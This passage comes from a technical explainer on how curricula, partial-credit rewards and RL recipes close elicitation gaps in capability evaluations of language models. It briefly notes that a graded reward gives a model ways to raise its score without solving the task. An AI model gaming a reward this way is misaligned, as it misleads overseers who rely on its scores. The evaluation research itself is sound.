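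A transformer with enough layers can represent the cycle task, but learning it from examples of a single size became roughly exponentially harder as $n$ grew. A network with 10 million weights failed at $n = 7$ even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new puzzles each, or about 51 million puzzles. The difficulty grew similarly for networks with 25 million and 85 million weights.

Abbe and colleagues then tried three ways of adding smaller puzzles:

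- When they mixed all sizes from 2 to 7 at random, the network began to beat chance on size 7 within the first 30,000 steps.
- When they introduced the sizes in order and kept the earlier ones in training, it began to beat chance later than with the random mixture but reached high accuracy slightly sooner.
- When they introduced the sizes in order and dropped each one after the network had mastered it, learning was faster still, though the network forgot the smaller sizes.

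Training succeeded only when it included easier puzzles, and ordering the puzzles by difficulty saved some time. Training reached the hardest puzzles fastest with the naive curriculum. This agrees with the results of Naïr and colleagues on small code models, but not with the 2014 experiments on recurrent networks, where such a schedule sometimes did worse than no curriculum.

Training data that showed the network how to write out its path around the ring, point by point, helped far more than any of the three, and the network easily learned much larger puzzles. Abbe and colleagues also conjectured that giving a network room to write is not enough without examples of what to write, and they proved this for the three-ring variant.

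### Staged search in a pretrained model

All these networks started from random weights, but an evaluator usually starts from a pretrained model, which may already manage parts of a task. Suppose a task takes eight steps and the model guesses each one correctly with probability 0.1. It gets all eight right with probability $0.1^8$, so it needs about 100 million attempts on average to succeed once. Until it succeeds, reinforcement learning that rewards only complete solutions gives it no reward.

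Now suppose that the trainer can set the first step as a task of its own. The model succeeds after about 10 attempts, and training makes the step reliable. The second step then takes about 10 more, and so on:

$$\underbrace{10 \times 10 \times \cdots \times 10}_{8 \text{ factors}} = 100{,}000{,}000 \qquad \text{against} \qquad \underbrace{10 + 10 + \cdots + 10}_{8 \text{ terms}} = 80$$

Real training needs more than one success to make a step reliable. If it needed 1,000, the totals would be 100 billion and 80,000, but their ratio would not change.

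Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theory in *Provable Sample Efficiency of Curriculum Post-Training for Transformer Reasoning*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They first observe that a curriculum saves data if and only if its stages together need less data than learning the target directly. The saving is exponential when each of $L$ stages needs about the $L$-th root of the data needed for direct learning. For example, if direct learning needs 100 million examples, each of eight stages would need about 10.

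Each stage therefore has to be much easier than the full task for a model that has completed the previous stage. One large jump in difficulty can remove most of the saving. If the trainer in the example can teach the first four steps one at a time but has to teach the last four together, the total rises from 80 attempts to about 10,040.

The paper's main theorem covers a transformer that solves a problem by choosing among about $d$ options at each of $k$ steps and then deciding to stop. Direct training needs at least about $d^{2k+2}$ samples, while a curriculum needs at most about $(k+1)d^2$. With ten options and eight decisions, including the decision to stop, these come to $10^{16}$ and 800, ignoring constants and logarithms. The numbers are larger than in the simple calculation because a wrong chain of steps can still reach the right answer by luck, which happens half the time in a yes-or-no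 problem. The trainer must then detect that the right choice earns a reward slightly more often than the others, and the number of samples this takes grows with the inverse square of the difference.

The theorem rests on strong conditions:

- The pretrained model spreads its probability evenly over the permitted next steps.
- It can already carry out each basic operation, such as adding two numbers, and only has to learn which operations to chain together.
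- The trainer can check the result at every intermediate stage.

The theorem covers two kinds of curriculum. One trains the model on progressively longer chains. The other gives the model the first part of a correct solution, which is clearly outside help, and shortens this hint as training goes on. The comparison is slightly uneven, since direct training gets a single gradient step and a curriculum gets one per stage. A companion theorem about searching for the solution without any training avoids this problem, because it holds for any search strategy that checks only final answers, and the gap is still exponential.

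Bu and colleagues tested the theory on a parity problem. The model sees eight bits and must report whether the number of ones in three secret positions is odd. Both curricula succeeded after 76 samples, while direct training took 1,600,076. A short program could quickly try all 56 ways to choose three positions out of eight, so the large number of samples is due to the training method rather than the problem.

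On more realistic problems the gains were much smaller. Bu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The table shows averages over values of $k$ from 1 to 256:

| Task | Before fine-tuning | No curriculum | Longer chains | Shorter hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 18.5% | 36.0% | 40.5% | 42.6% |
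| MATH (competition problems) | 16.5% | 36.3% | 38.2% | 33.8% |
| Blocksworld (plan how to restack blocks) | 5.1% | 8.3% | 8.4% | 9.2% |

The hint curriculum did worse than ordinary training on MATH. On Blocksworld it raised the average but lowered the score at 256 attempts from 19.7% to 12.4%, below the untrained model's 13.7%. The gains were probably modest because the model could solve about half the Countdown problems in 256 attempts before any fine-tuning, so direct training had plenty of successes to learn from.

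### Easier problems without intermediate rewards

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) drops the demanding requirement that a trainer check every intermediate stage. The network is given two chains of $n$ linked points and a starting point on one of them, and must name the point at the end of that chain. It may move from point to point before it answers, but its reward depends only on the end it reaches. Easy examples start near the end of the chain.

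If a fixed share of the training examples are easy, the network learns to follow the chain link by link from any starting point, and the time this takes grows only with the square of $n$. If every example starts far from the end, the network's behaviour hardly changes for a time that grows exponentially with $n$.

The difference arises because an untrained network on a long journey almost always jumps to some unrelated point along the way. After that it is equally likely to reach either end, so its reward carries almost no information about whether its earlier moves were good. On a short journey, a step in the right direction noticeably raises the chance of a reward.

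The theorems cover only a very simple one-layer transformer, but Ran-Milo and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained it by reinforcement learning to solve systems of arithmetic equations in which variables depend on one another, and tested it on problems at difficulty level 15:

| Training problems | Accuracy at level 15 |
|---|---|
| Level 15 only | 52.9% |
| Levels 1 to 15, mixed | 96.2% |
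| Levels 1 to 10, mixed | 91.6% |

An evaluator who trained only on problems like those in the test would have reported 52.9% for a model that could reach 96.2%. Longer training would probably not have closed the gap, because progress had already levelled off. Variety did not fully explain the gap either. In a control experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues held the training budget, number of difficulty levels and share of the hardest problems constant, and the model still did substantially better when some problems were simple. But training on very simple problems alone failed, so the easier problems have to extend far enough towards the target difficulty.

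The model trained on a mix of easier and harder problems, which did not need to be ordered by difficulty. The result is among the clearest evidence that adding easier problems alone can close a large elicitation gap in a pretrained language model. It comes from one type of mathematical problem, though a Llama model of similar size behaved the same way.

Sometimes the learner can make the easier problems itself. In *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026) study long computations in which the same rule updates a state at every step, so any stretch of the computation is a smaller problem of the same kind. They proved that a model needs a reasonable success rate only on short stretches, which an algorithm can combine into longer ones. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 10 steps in a row about 35% of the time, but 1,000 steps in a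 row only about once in $10^{46}$ attempts.

This result assumes that the computation is deterministic and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. A companion paper, *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026), drops the assumption about the state and uses the model's own performance to choose which existing problems to train on. This provably improves on standard fine-tuning and doesn't require anyone to rank the problems by difficulty, so a trainer may be able to get some of the benefit of a tailored curriculum without much expertise.

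### From these tasks to dangerous ones

None of these theorems concerns a task that could cause serious harm, and it is unclear how many such tasks have the structure the proofs require. The exponential bounds apply when a partly correct attempt looks no better than a completely wrong one. Breaking into a computer network involves a chain of dependent steps, but an intruder can often tell whether a step worked, for instance because a password opens an account, and a trainer could reward that step directly. The condition may better fit a long laboratory procedure in which an early mistake shows up only in the final product.

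The theorems also leave open what a pretrained model can already do. Wang and colleagues and Abbe and colleagues started with networks that had no intermediate skills at all, whereas a large language model may have picked up many of them from its training text. In the eight-step example, this changes the answer completely:

| Chance of getting each step right | Attempts needed directly | Attempts needed in stages |
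|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100,000,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 256 | 16 |
| 0.8 | about 6 | 10 |

At 0.8, going stage by stage takes more attempts than tackling the whole task. An evaluator can roughly estimate which row applies by testing the model on the individual steps, if they know what the steps are.

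## Reinforcement learning on puzzles the model never solves

An evaluator who does not know the intermediate steps of a task will usually train the model on the whole task and watch the score. If the model never succeeds, ordinary reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce, and the score can stay at zero for the whole run. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on puzzles it could not initially solve. With the usual reward, its score stayed at zero. When they used a different reward for roughly the first hundred training steps, the same model went on to solve all the test puzzles.

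### Puzzles in an unfamiliar language

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours. A factory has two kinds of machine. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour. A painter adds a colour at the end. In a blog post about the work, Sun, Cao and colleagues compare a factory to a Turing machine (a textbook model of a computer) that can read only at the left end of its tape and write only at the right.

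They turned the game into a text language, so that a language model could write factories as programs. This program accepts any robot whose tape starts with blue and then red:

```
START start:
    NEXT first
PULLER_RB first:
    [B] second
PULLER_RB second:
    [R] end
END end
```

The puller `first` removes the front colour, then sends the robot to `second` only if that colour was blue. A colour with no listed route leads to rejection, as does an endless loop.

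The model is unlikely to have seen anything like this in pre-training. Old websites kept solutions to the original game only as images, the text language was new, and Sun and colleagues wrote their own puzzles instead of reusing the game's levels. Ordinary programming habits also help less than usual, since the language has no variables or lists. The puzzles fall into 14 families, which they sorted into four tiers according to how well four well-known language models did on them. Seven of the families matter here:

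| Family | Tier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| START | Basic | Accept tapes that start with BR |
| EXACT | Basic | Accept only the tape RBB |
| APPEND | Basic | Add RBR to the end |
| HAS | Easy | Accept tapes with RYY anywhere in them |
| REGEX | Easy | Accept RBR repeated any number of times, with or without a final B |
| COMPR | Easy | Read blue as 1 and red as 0, and accept binary numbers of 13 or more |
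| PREPEND | Medium | Put BR at the front |

The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on 742 HAS puzzles and used another 100 for testing. Before training, the model scored 0% at pass@128, meaning that all 128 attempts failed on every test puzzle. An attempt succeeds only if the program handles every test tape correctly.

"Easy" describes how larger models did, and a failed attempt that Sun and colleagues print in full shows what this one was missing. The puzzle was to accept any tape that contains BRRR. The table compares that program with one that the model wrote after successful training:

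| Matched so far | Next is red, before | Next is red, after | Next is blue, before | Next is blue, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Reject | Keep looking | Go to B | Go to B |
| B | Go to BR | Go to BR | Reject | Stay at B |
| BR | Go to BRR | Go to BRR | Reject | Back to B |
| BRR | Accept | Accept | Reject | Back to B |

The earlier program stops at the first mismatch, so it accepts only tapes that start with BRRR. That approach would work for a START puzzle. In the text before the program, the model had described the right general method, which is a machine that tracks how much of the pattern it has matched, but it lacked the rule for what to do when a match fails partway. This suggests the model already had part of the skill, so it is hard to say whether HAS was latent or learnable.

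### Why a group of failures has no gradient

Training used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for RLVR. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts, or rollouts, at each puzzle, and a program gives each attempt a reward $R_i$, here 1 for a fully correct factory and 0 for anything else. GRPO then computes an advantage for each attempt, which measures how much better it did than its group. *LatentRevise* (2026) gives the usual formula:

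$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s + \varepsilon}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the group's mean reward, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Leaving aside a safeguard that limits the size of each change, training moves the weights in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_i)$$

where $p_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model produces attempt $y_i$. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

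Suppose one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the success has an advantage of about 3.9 and each failure has an advantage of about −0.26. The update strongly favours the program that worked. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero, $g$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the attempts. The gradient is also zero when all 16 succeed, but then the model has little left to learn.

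If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the whole group fails with probability $(1-p)^G$, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. Sun and colleagues used 48 puzzles per training step with 16 rollouts each, or 768 attempts. If the success rate is the same on every puzzle, groups with at least one success turn up this often:

| Success rate per attempt | Share of groups with a success | Informative groups |
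|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | About 7 per step |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6% | About 3 every 4 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.16% | 1 every 13 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0016% | 1 every 1,300 steps |
| 0 | 0% | None |

A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100s (high-end AI chips). At a success rate of 1 in a million, the first informative group would take about four days to appear on average, and it would be one of 48 groups in a single small update.

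A score of zero at pass@128 does not show which of the lower rows applies. On 100 test puzzles, it means that all 12,800 attempts failed. That would happen about 28% of the time if each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and about 99% of the time if the chance were 1 in a million. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only an average success rate above roughly 1 in 4,300. The evidence about any one puzzle is weaker, because a model with a 1% chance of solving it on each attempt would fail all 128 attempts about 28% of the time.

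For this reason, researchers usually define such problems by a number of attempts. *LatentRevise* calls a problem "zero-hit" when all the rollouts in the current budget fail. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) distinguishes a success rate of exactly zero, where no amount of sampling helps, from one slightly above zero, where the signal exists but is negligible at any realistic number of rollouts. Performance would look equally flat to an evaluator in both cases.

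A different formula can give failures some weight. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested several, including one that gives every wrong attempt an advantage of −1 even when the whole group fails. On arithmetic puzzles, the model's success rate rose from about 2.5% to about 80% with the best of these formulas and to about 74% with GRPO. But that model could already solve some of the puzzles. When a model solves none, penalizing its failed attempts makes them less likely without providing any information about what should replace them.

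### Partial credit, then all or nothing

Training on HAS with the all-or-nothing reward stalled, as the calculation predicts. Sun and colleagues then kept the same puzzles but rewarded each program for the share of the puzzle's test tapes it handled correctly. Two wrong programs might then get 0.5 and 0.7 instead of both getting 0, which gives the group a gradient.

Partial credit was not enough by itself. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1 program in 10,000 fully correct. One likely reason is that a wrong program can earn a lot of credit. The failed BRRR plan gives the right answer for every tape without BRRR and for every tape that starts with it. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that went wrong, warns that a graded reward keeps the gradient from vanishing but also gives the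 model more ways to raise its score without solving the task.

The training method that worked used partial credit only as a warm-up, then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the rate rose abruptly, and the trained model reached 100% on the test puzzles.

On the same puzzles, the same model scored 0% with the default recipe and 100% with a better one, which is the largest possible elicitation gap. This part of the experiment used no curriculum, because every training puzzle came from the same family as the test puzzles. During the warm-up, the trainer's program scored attempts more finely, which gave the model information about near misses that the final reward leaves out.

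An evaluator could easily have stopped too soon. At the reported speed, the warm-up and plateau together took about 40 hours. Someone with the same 16 chips for one day would have stopped about 230 steps into the plateau, when the success rate was below 1%, and would probably have recorded that the model could not do the task.

The published settings list a single random seed, so the plateau might be shorter or much longer in another run. But Sun and colleagues also saw the late jump when they trained Nemotron-14B on HAS, and when they trained the Qwen model on REGEX and on programs that simulate bouncing balls. On REGEX, performance collapsed when they kept training after the jump. An evaluator who scored only the final weights of such a run could miss a skill that the model had shown earlier, so intermediate versions are worth saving and testing.

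They also tried to make the jump come earlier. Whenever a puzzle came up again, they included up to three of the model's recent successful attempts at it in the new group. This worked, but the rise afterwards was slower. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue also made the jump come earlier, but training became less stable. The warm-up also helped on puzzles the model could occasionally solve. On REGEX, starting with 100 steps of partial credit led to faster and steadier learning than using the all-or-nothing reward from the start.

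### Why the score stays flat and then jumps

Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking. The term comes from work on small networks that memorize their training examples and only much later do well on new ones. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the score on the training puzzles was also flat before the jump, so the delay needs another explanation.

Part of it may lie in how GRPO weights problems. Heckel and colleagues show that, with an all-or-nothing reward, the method in effect gives each problem a weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is close to zero when success is rare. Consider the simplest case, in which a single adjustable number sets the log-odds of success. The success rate responds to a small change in the log-odds in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so it grows as

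$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto \big(p(1-p)\big)^{3/2}$$

Under this equation, going from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 takes about seven times as long as going from 1 in 100 to 90%. Steady training would then look like a long plateau followed by a jump, even though the model made no sudden discovery. The equation leaves out the noise from rare successes and how progress on one puzzle carries over to others, so it accounts for the shape of the curve but not the figure of 450 steps.

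Tasks with many steps add to the effect, because early progress on the steps barely raises the final score. On a 20-step task, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 90% lifts overall success only from about 0.1% to 12%, while raising it further to 99% lifts overall success to 82%. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified transformer that such hidden progress can continue through a long plateau, and that plateaus are longest when the training set has short and very long problems but none of intermediate length.

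An evaluator can look for hidden progress by tracking a finer measure than the final score, such as the share of tests passed. But this measure can also miss progress. On HAS, it had levelled off well before the jump.

### Two easier families, two outcomes

Sun and colleagues also tested whether easier puzzles could replace the partial-credit warm-up. They first trained the model on 350 puzzles from START, APPEND and EXACT. They then trained one version on 560 REGEX puzzles and another on 535 COMPR puzzles, and finally trained both on HAS.

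| First stage | Second stage | Result on HAS |
|---|---|---|
| START, APPEND, EXACT | REGEX | Near-complete mastery |
| START, APPEND, EXACT | COMPR | Stuck at a low success rate |

REGEX and COMPR are in the same tier and were about equally hard for the four language models. The two second stages were also about the same size. The difference, according to Sun and colleagues, was how much the easier family had in common with the target. REGEX and HAS both involve finding patterns in a row of colours, while COMPR involves reading the row as a number and comparing it with a threshold.

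The explanation is plausible, and the failed BRRR program makes it more concrete. A factory that accepts RBR repeated any number of times has to return to an earlier point in its own program, and the failed program never does that when a match breaks off. But the explanation came after the result and rests on two families. Nobody measured how much structure those families share with HAS, or used such a measure to predict which other families would help. The comparison also has no mixed-training run, so it cannot show whether training in stages was necessary.

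The COMPR result is the more worrying of the two for evaluators. An evaluator who chose easier tasks by difficulty alone could reasonably have picked COMPR, seen the curriculum fail, and concluded with more confidence than before that the model could not learn HAS. Failure with one curriculum is weak evidence that others would fail, unless the evaluator has some reason to think that its easier tasks teach the skills required for the target task.

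Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same pattern independently and did include mixed training. Their task is to find a path through a star-shaped network, from the centre to the end of one branch. With 10 branches of 10 points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, and training on that task alone left it at zero. They then added easier networks in equal proportion:

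| Easier networks in the mixture | Result on 10 branches of 10 points |
|---|---|
| None | Not learned |
| 2 branches of 5 points | Not learned |
| 5 branches of 2 points | Not learned |
| 5 branches of 5 points | Learned |
| All three sizes | Learned |

The model's written reasoning shows why two of the mixtures failed. After training with two-branch networks, it often checked two branches and then committed to an answer. After training with two-point branches, it looked up a single link and never backtracked. Both habits work on the easy networks but fail on the hard one. Including all three sizes worked and didn't require knowing in advance which of them was useful, so an evaluator could easily try it. Prakash and Buvanesh tested it only on this one kind of task.

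They also tried three methods designed for rare rewards, and all three failed on the hard networks. Two of them score each step of an attempt by finishing the attempt from that point several times and counting the successes. If every completion fails, these scores are also zero. The partial credit for HAS avoided this problem because it scored wrong programs directly on the test tapes. The third method, which encourages at least one success among many attempts, penalized failures so heavily that the model began repeating the same characters.

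The spacing of the easier problems can matter as much as their type. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to multiply two numbers of equal length. Its accuracy passed 90% within 100 steps when it trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps when it trained only on five-digit numbers. When the training set mixed every length from three to nine digits, accuracy on each length began to climb soon after accuracy on the length below it. When the set included only three, six and nine digits, accuracy on the nine-digit problems stayed at zero. A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, learned five-digit and even six-digit multiplication without any easier problems. A default recipe that is adequate for one model can therefore badly mislead evaluators about another.

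### Where the recipe stopped working

The partial-credit warm-up failed on PREPEND, where the factory has to put colours at the front of the tape. Painters can add colours only at the end, so the program needs a workaround. It can paint a marker followed by the new colours, move the original colours one by one from the front to the back until the marker is at the front, and then remove the marker. The share of tests passed rose a little during the warm-up and then levelled off, and no program was ever fully correct.

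Sun and colleagues conclude that the warm-up depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the puzzles. PREPEND may be beyond a model of this size, or it may need a training recipe that they did not try, such as a curriculum of puzzles about moving colours from front to back. The evidence cannot show which explanation is right. An evaluator would have had the same sort of evidence for HAS before anyone tried partial credit.

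They measured how far newly learned skills extend with the bouncing-ball programs. The model had to write code that predicts where a ball will be after it has bounced around inside a polygon, which might itself be moving or rotating. They trained it for 300 steps on 6,000 problems from the lowest tier, some of which it could already solve. The success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% near step 200. The trained model then did as follows on new problems:

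| New problems | Share solved |
|---|---|
| Same tier as in training | 70–85% |
| One tier harder | 50–75% |
| Two tiers harder | 15–50% |
| Three tiers harder | Below 10% |
| Trained skills in new combinations | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat exactly | Near 0% |

After training, the model could combine skills it had learned separately, which it could hardly do before. But it did not find the different approach that the repeating paths require. A high score on a proxy task may therefore overstate what a model could do on a harder version, even when training has brought out everything the model can do on the proxy.

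### Training runs that fail silently

A run without informative groups can look much like a slow one. Verma describes a first serious attempt at reinforcement learning in which the reward was exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. The base model could not do the task and the training set contained nothing easier, so every attempt in every group failed. The run used computing time but taught the model nothing. An evaluator who reported the score after such a run would in effect be reporting the base model's score while implying a much stronger test.

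A model can also fail every attempt for a trivial reason. In another of Verma's runs, on an arithmetic puzzle, a limit of 256 tokens (word fragments) cut off every attempt before it reached an answer. With a limit of 1,024, the same setup came close to the maximum reward. If this had been a capability evaluation, the 256-token limit would have produced a very low score that had nothing to do with the model's arithmetic ability.

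The opposite mistake is to stop a run while the model is still learning. Verma nearly stopped a run on competition mathematics because about 70% of its steps showed zero reward and zero loss. In the remaining steps, some attempts succeeded and others failed, with an average reward of 0.48, and the model was learning steadily.

Verma recommends recording the share of groups in which every attempt gets the same score, and deciding in advance to stop if the early steps produce no reward and no groups with mixed scores. This rule saves money and would have ended the 156-step run early. It would also have ended the all-or-nothing run on HAS. Stopping that run was right, but it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not learn the task. The same record would have been hard to interpret during the plateau after the warm-up, because at a success rate of 1 in 10,000, every attempt fails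 in about 99.8% of groups, and only about one step in 13 includes a success.

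## Mathematics problems left unsolved after 256 attempts

Reinforcement learning took a model from no success to complete success on the factory puzzles, but those puzzles were artificial and all of one kind. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does anything similar for mathematics, where a model has already seen many worked examples in pre-training. Some find that it only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already produce occasionally, while others find that it leads to new ones. If the first group is right, an evaluator could estimate the limit of what RLVR can achieve by sampling the model many times before RLVR.

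### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR at many values of pass@k. At $k = 1$ this measures how reliably a model solves problems. At large $k$ it measures how many problems the model can solve at all. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others:

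| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's success rate on the first attempt, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. The same pattern appeared in coding and visual reasoning, and six training algorithms gave similar results. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. A version trained with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

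Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did better. A distilled model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR does not take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Part of their evidence is thin, because they checked whether the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model by measuring the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers on only two AIME problems. They also tested a limited set of training recipes. Raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly improved pass@128, and they left open whether much larger training runs would let the trained model overtake the base model.

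The loss at large $k$ may come from the training recipe. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces it to problems that the base model rarely solves. A group of rollouts seldom contains a correct solution to such a problem, so training seldom reinforces these solutions, and updates from other problems can make them even less likely. Zhou kept the model close to its original behaviour on these problems and trained it normally on the rest. In three training runs, this outperformed ordinary GRPO both at one attempt and at many.

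Other researchers report clear gains at large $k$. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao et al., 2025) found that much longer training can uncover strategies "inaccessible to base models, even under extensive sampling". NVIDIA, whose researchers developed the method, later reported that the method's progress levelled off, and presented a successor that makes more attempts at each problem.

*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a case from outside mathematics, in which a model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do. On about 300 test problems, pass@256 was 85.7% before reinforcement learning and 96.3% after it. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model could not solve in 256 attempts, and the starting model solved one that the trained model could not. The gap in pass rate narrowed from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so the starting model might have solved some of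 the 33 with more attempts.

These results are compatible if the outcome depends on the task and the training recipe. In that case, the findings of Yue and colleagues apply to the common recipes and models they tested, and an evaluator can't treat a base model's pass@256 as a ceiling on what training could achieve.

### Sorting problems by the first correct attempt

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues designed a curriculum to get past that apparent ceiling. A model is known to learn nothing from a problem when every rollout fails, so they find such problems, show the model worked solutions to a few of them, and then return to reinforcement learning.

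They first let the model make 256 attempts at every training problem, three times over, and average the position of the first correct attempt. This sorts the problems into five groups. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 1,948 training problems fell out as follows:

| Group | First correct attempt | Problems before training | Problems after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 24 | 736 |
| Medium | 2 to 8 | 1,343 | 1,027 |
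| Hard | 9 to 32 | 354 | 59 |
| Frontier | 33 to 256 | 166 | 75 |
| Beyond | None in 256 | 61 | 51 |

Next, a stronger model writes solutions to about 10 Frontier and 10 Beyond problems, chosen from those nearest the lower edge of each group. It is prompted to justify each step, check its work halfway, consider another method and confirm that the result is consistent. The student model then undergoes a small amount of supervised fine-tuning on these solutions. In practice, each round used 20 to 43 solutions, and each student was trained on 60 to 103 over the three rounds.

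Each round ends with ordinary GRPO on a chosen range of groups, such as Medium to Beyond. The range should contain plenty of problems that the model sometimes solves, and otherwise as many hard ones as possible. The model then attempts all the problems again, and the next round starts from the new grouping.

The ranges did not generally move from easy to hard. Qwen3-8B trained on Medium to Beyond problems in all three rounds. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with only Beyond problems and finished with all five groups, which is closer to the reverse of a naive curriculum. The method is a tailored curriculum in that it adapts the training set to the learner, but it is a poor test of whether easy problems should come first.

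Most of the movement in the table was towards greater reliability on problems the model could already solve. The Beyond group shrank by only 10 for Qwen2.5-7B, because 21 problems left it and 11 entered. It shrank more for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 113 to 45, and for Qwen3-8B, from 88 to 48. The student had studied solutions to some of these problems, so performance on new problems is better evidence.

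### Gains on new problems

Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. The table gives each model's pass@256 averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum | Gain over untrained | Gain over RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1% | 66.3% | 73.2% | 8.0 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6% | 48.6% | 64.6% | 11.0 | 16.0 |
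| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 56.6% | 59.4% | 17.0 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0% | 34.0% | 56.0% | 7.0 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0% | 36.9% | 40.8% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| Average | 49.0% | 48.5% | 58.8% | 9.8 | 10.3 |

Ordinary RLVR lowered the average by half a point, much as Yue and colleagues would predict, while the curriculum raised it for every model. The size of the curriculum's advantage is less certain than the average suggests. It is largest for Llama, where ordinary RLVR went badly wrong, cutting pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%. A better-tuned ordinary run might have closed much of that gap. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary RLVR produced most of the gain and beat the curriculum on two of the three benchmarks.

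The two AIME sets contain 60 of the 560 test problems but make up two-thirds of each average. Solving one more AIME problem raises the score on that year's contest by 3.3 points. On MATH500 alone, the gains over the untrained models ranged from 0.8 to 14.4 points.

### Why pass@256 is only a proxy

The untrained scores in this experiment are suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problem at the first attempt and 16.7% of them in 256 attempts. BME AI Toolbox's *DeepSeek R1*, a page in a model catalogue, lists the same model at 86.0% on the same contest. It lists Qwen3-8B, which also scored zero at the first attempt here, at 76.0%. Something in the test setup probably lowered both models' scores, possibly a tight limit on answer length, as in the arithmetic run that Verma describes. Some of the apparent new ability may therefore be existing ability that training made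 visible again under those test conditions. Without these two models, the average gain over the untrained models is 8.7 points.

In the curriculum experiment, Qwen2.5-7B solved 40% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts before training and 52% after. Yue and colleagues got 77% from the base model with up to 1,024 attempts. The two groups used different test conditions, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the base model might have solved some of the newly solved problems if given more attempts.

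Problems can also switch between solved and unsolved by chance. As with the factory puzzles, 256 failures in a row only put an upper limit on the success rate, here about 1.2%. If a model with a success rate of 1 in 500 fails a problem 256 times, it still has a 40% chance of solving it in another 256 attempts without any training. After the curriculum, Llama solved 90 of the 170 test problems it had failed in every earlier attempt, but it also failed 21 that it had previously solved.

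Some correct answers are lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one about 23% of the time. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues removed the 12 of 30 AIME 2024 problems that the base model could occasionally answer without any reasoning. They then read the model's working on the hardest remaining problems. Of the seven that the base model had solved, five had at least one sound solution and one was unclear. The base model's successes were therefore mostly not lucky guesses, but checking only final answers wouldn't show this.

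### Separating the schedule from the teacher

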